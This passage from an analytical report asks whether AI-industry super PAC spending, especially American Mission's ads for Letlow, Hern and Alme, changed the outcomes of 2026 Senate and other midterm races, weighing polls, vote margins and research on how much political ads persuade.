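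Other groups took Alme's general election more seriously. The American Leadership Fund, a super PAC tied to Daines, began running television and radio ads for him soon after he entered the race. According to Public Domain, the fund promised in the ads that he would protect public lands, gun rights and "conservative values", but it had given $1.35 million to a nonprofit that wants to sell or donate federal land to the states. After the primary, AFP Action, the super PAC of the conservative network Americans for Prosperity, announced $6.3 million in advertising on the cost of living across several Senate states, without saying how much would go to Montana. Its adviser Jesse Ramos gave a motive unrelated to AI, saying the state could decide whether the Senate had a "conservative policy majority".

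| State | Group | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Defending Our Values | For Hern | $808,341 |
| Oklahoma | American Mission | For Hern | $473,518 |
| Montana | All outside groups in the Democratic primary | For or against Neill and Bankhead | More than $5 million |
| Montana | Montana Freedom PAC | For Bodnar | More than $1 million by early August |
| Montana | American Mission | For Alme | About $286,000 |
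| Several, including Montana | AFP Action | For Alme and other Senate candidates | $6.3 million |

American Mission was a minor spender in Montana, even though the race was cheap by the state's standards. According to *More outside groups getting involved in Montana U.S. Senate race* (Ambarian, 2026), outside groups had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads in the state's recent Senate elections, but the 2026 race had drawn much less outside spending by late September.

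### Alme's win over a divided opposition

Many Democratic leaders spent the summer trying to get their nominee, Bankhead, out of the race. Former senator Jon Tester, the last Democrat to hold federal office in Montana, had endorsed Bodnar, and groups that usually support Democrats were also backing him, News From The States reported. From mid-July, Montana Freedom PAC paid for signs and digital ads suggesting that Bankhead should leave, but she stayed in past the August deadline. On 12 October the chair of the state Democratic Party, Shannon O'Brien, resigned so that she could endorse Bodnar.

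A mid-October poll by Quantus Insights, a Republican firm, had Alme ahead of Bodnar by 46 to 29 per cent. A week later, a poll by Concord Public Opinion Partners, a Democratic firm, had Bodnar ahead by 39 to 38. Forecasters rated the seat likely or safe for Republicans throughout the final week.

Alme won with 235,693 votes (48.1 per cent). Bodnar received 184,574 (37.7 per cent), Bankhead 59,984 (12.3 per cent) and the Libertarian Kyle Austin 9,018 (1.8 per cent). KPAX's *Republican Kurt Alme wins Montana US Senate race* (2026) reported Bodnar's concession, and The Associated Press' *Republican Kurt Alme wins election to U.S. Senate from Montana* (2026) declared the result early on 4 November.

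Alme's margin of more than ten points makes the race look safer than it was. Bodnar and Bankhead together received 8,865 more votes than Alme. Without Bankhead in the race, Bodnar would have needed at least 85 per cent of her voters to win, and more if any of the others had switched to Alme. That is a high proportion, especially as these voters had already ignored months of appeals to abandon her. Alme would probably still have won a two-way race, but by much less.

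## How to judge whether the money changed the results

Letlow, Hern and Alme all won their nominations and then their seats. American Mission deserves credit only if at least one of those results would have been different without its ads. Nobody can rerun an election, but four questions narrow the possibilities:

1. Was the candidate already ahead when the money arrived?
2. Did the ads run before people voted?
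3. How large was the spending compared with everyone else's, and with the margin of victory?
4. What else could explain the win?

### Why a high win rate proves little

Suppose a group backs 28 candidates who each have a 90 per cent chance of winning before it spends anything. If its money has no effect, about 25 of them will still win. By the end of June, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 races and lost one, with two primaries still to come. A group that backed such favourites in 26 races, with ads that had no effect, would have about a one in four chance of doing at least as well.

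A favourite's chance of winning also can't rise much. If ads raised each candidate's chance from 90 to 92 per cent, it would take roughly 900 races to distinguish that effect from luck. Close races are more informative. If a group backed 20 candidates with even chances and 15 won, luck would be a poor explanation, because it would produce 15 or more wins only about one time in fifty. But the group might just have been better than the forecasters at picking winners.

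No one has published the odds of winning for all of Leading the Future's candidates, but some odds exist for candidates backed by the crypto industry, whose approach it copied. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the 39 candidates whom the advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed in 2024. Of these, 27 had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 32, including those 27, had at least a 75 per cent chance. On those odds, at least about 28 should have won without any help.

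The rival Public First network had won 10 of its 11 races by the end of June, according to CNBC. Two networks with conflicting aims can both win most of their races if both mostly back favourites.

### What researchers know about political ads

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In these experiments, researchers randomly chose which voters a campaign contacted, then compared their choices with those of voters who weren't chosen. The best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television ads.

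John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied election results from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). One of their methods compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads. Advertising changed votes at every level of office, but much more in contests below the presidency, including Senate races. It worked mainly by persuading voters and did little to raise turnout among a party's own supporters.

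The effects of campaign ads can fade quickly. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and colleagues randomize about $2 million of television and radio advertising. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the heaviest advertising raised his support by around five percentage points, but that most of the gain soon disappeared.

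Newer experiments point to small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Vavreck showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people for *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020). The average ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect did not differ substantially in the primaries. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues tested an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump on two million voters in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (2023). Average turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, though the fall could have been due to chance.

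This research suggests that ads in a Senate primary can gain a candidate a few points at most, and are most likely to help when they run shortly before the vote and the other side can't match them. American Mission's ads for Letlow ran shortly before the vote, and Fleming probably couldn't match them because he had little outside help.

### The three candidates

The last column below is the number of voters who would have had to switch to another candidate to change the result.

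| Contest | Lead before the ads | Ads before the vote? | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letlow, June runoff | 1 to 17 points | Yes | 21,706 (6.9%) |
| Hern, June primary | 33 points | Less than half the money | About 75,700 (20%) |
| Alme, June primary | 58 points | Probably | About 52,400 (31%) |
| Letlow, November | Double digits expected | Yes | 12,976 (0.9%) |

Hern's and Alme's nominations fail on the first question, because no experiment has found an effect nearly large enough to account for them. For Hern, the last column gives the number needed to force a runoff, in which he would have been the clear favourite. In November Hern won by about 200,000 votes and Alme by about 51,000. American Mission is not known to have spent on either of them after early July.

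Letlow's runoff is harder to judge because the polls disagreed about her lead. If she was already far ahead in May, the ads were unnecessary. If she and Fleming were tied in mid-June, about 7 per cent of voters shifted in the last days. The heaviest advertising in Texas produced a smaller shift than that, so the Accountability Project's much larger campaign and Trump's late appeals are more likely causes than American Mission's ads.

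Outside money was also plentiful in Louisiana. The anonymous dashboard *Louisiana Senate* (2026) put outside spending at $13.6 million by 25 April, before the first round. It wrongly lists Fellowship PAC, which supported Letlow, as opposing her, so its total is more useful than its labels. McKinnon reports in *Louisiana Senate Primary Tests Power of Trump Endorsement* that a super PAC aligned with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had pledged $1 million to Letlow, and that Trump's own super PAC held more than $300 million. If American Mission had stayed out, one of these groups could easily have replaced its ads.

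The November election is the only contest where the money could plausibly have mattered. Citation Needed attributes $1.2 million in support for Letlow to American Mission alone, which confirms that the super PAC spent around $500,000 more after the runoff. She won by 25,950 votes, so to decide the election, the ads bought with that $500,000 would have had to change about 13,000 voters' minds, at roughly $39 each.

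It is possible but unlikely that American Mission's ads changed the result. Voters in a general election can rely on party labels, and the ads competed for attention with other Republican advertising and Trump's rally. A researcher could use broadcasters' political files to find where the ads ran, then compare parishes on either side of a television market boundary. But with only one election and such a small budget, ordinary differences between parishes would probably hide any effect.

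### The record in easier and harder contests

Leading the Future did best in Republican primaries. The candidates it backed won all three that it entered on the first night in March, and two more in Georgia in May. On the same day as the Georgia primaries, Andy Barr won the Kentucky Senate nomination by 64 to 28 per cent, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Several of these candidates had Trump's endorsement, so, as in the three Senate races, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the endorsement.

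Jim Kingston's win in Georgia is better evidence that the network's money made a difference. When the network announced its support in April, Trump had not endorsed anyone in the race, and Fox News reported that outside money "could prove decisive". American Mission spent about $960,000, and Kingston won without a runoff. A poll from before the ads ran would show whether he needed them to win.

The spending was less successful in Democratic primaries. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost, according to the headline of *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). Leading the Future spent $1.4 million there supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won.

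The network's biggest fight was in Manhattan, where it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, or 22 per cent of its direct election spending. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that opposing super PACs spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who received 39 per cent of the vote.

Leading the Future could count this as a success, but Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Calvin's view, the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. But the $19 million spent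 supporting Bores would also have made him better known, and we can't separate the two effects from the result alone.

Bores's policies also stayed in the race after his defeat, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centres and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda. When Axios asked Vlasto about the loss, he said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible for the defeat, but Lasher's similar policies may also explain it.

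The network's most expensive defeat in November was Darline Graham's in South Carolina, where it had spent $5.2 million on her, including money for her primary runoff. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", Stan reported. Laurie Buckhout, one of the three winners from March, lost her North Carolina House race. These two defeats and Jackson's account for $7.1 million, or 19 per cent of the network's direct spending. The total share spent on losing candidates is probably higher, because no public count covers all 50 races.

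These losses don't prove that the ads failed. Democrats did well nationally, and Graham might have lost by more without help. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. But a group that enters hard races should expect a lower win rate even when its ads work.

The crypto and AI groups' success rate in the primaries is lower when measured by dollars than by seats. White's election-night tally in *Election results* covers their spending in 88 seats. They got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent of the money was on the winning side, because a few expensive efforts failed.

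### Goodwill with future senators

Money can be useful to the people who spend it even if it changes no votes. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, says such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes laws, according to Michigan Public.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment that supports part of this argument. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when their office was told this. The donors had given directly to campaigns, so the finding may not fully apply to a super PAC. The experiment also measured access to meetings,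 and a senator can meet with donors and still vote against what they want.

The election changed the value of access to these three senators. Democrats won both chambers, according to *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026), so Republicans will not control the Senate's agenda. But a Democratic majority will probably need some Republican votes to pass an AI law, so Letlow, Hern and Alme could still matter.

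Votes on amendments that divide Republicans would be better evidence of the money's influence than a vote for the national framework itself. The evidence would be stronger if the three senators sided with the network more often than new Republican senators it did not fund. Hern's votes would still need careful interpretation, because he received more help from the rival network.

### Fear and a record to cite

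Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the attack on Bores was also a warning to other politicians. He told Rogelberg that, as Leading the Future sees it, anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

Other groups had shown that such a threat could be credible. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reported that pro-Israel groups spent nearly $8 million to remove Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky. A crypto super PAC spent nearly $5 million to unseat Al Green in Texas. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quotes a warning to Democrats that it will often be "easier to say nothing".

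Many candidates spoke up anyway. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, including one ad that attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. It found two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and counted ads on subjects as broad as the cost of living, so its figure overstates how many candidates defended AI regulation. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won a state Senate seat.

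These examples are evidence against deterrence, but they can't rule it out, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too frightened to write. A better test would be to follow state legislators who sponsored AI bills before the attacks on Bores and count how many introduced new ones afterwards. If the threat worked, legislators facing expensive primaries should have been less likely to introduce new bills than the others.

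If Letlow, Hern and Alme won, the pledge would give Leading the Future three more victories to advertise, but it did not directly threaten anyone. The group had already used its record this way. After the March primaries, its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios that the three winning candidates it had backed would be "champions for innovation in Congress".

The network's ads for Democrats make it even harder to read its record as evidence of support for its policies. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found an ad that praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", the opposite of the network's message in Texas.

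A super PAC's winning record can impress politicians, but an expensive defeat can make them doubt it. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, and he won. White argues that much of the super PACs' influence depends on fear, and that the industry's defeat weakened that fear.

The network says it is building allies for the long term, so the results may not appear until Congress votes on a national framework. Its critics think it has made the industry's position worse. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
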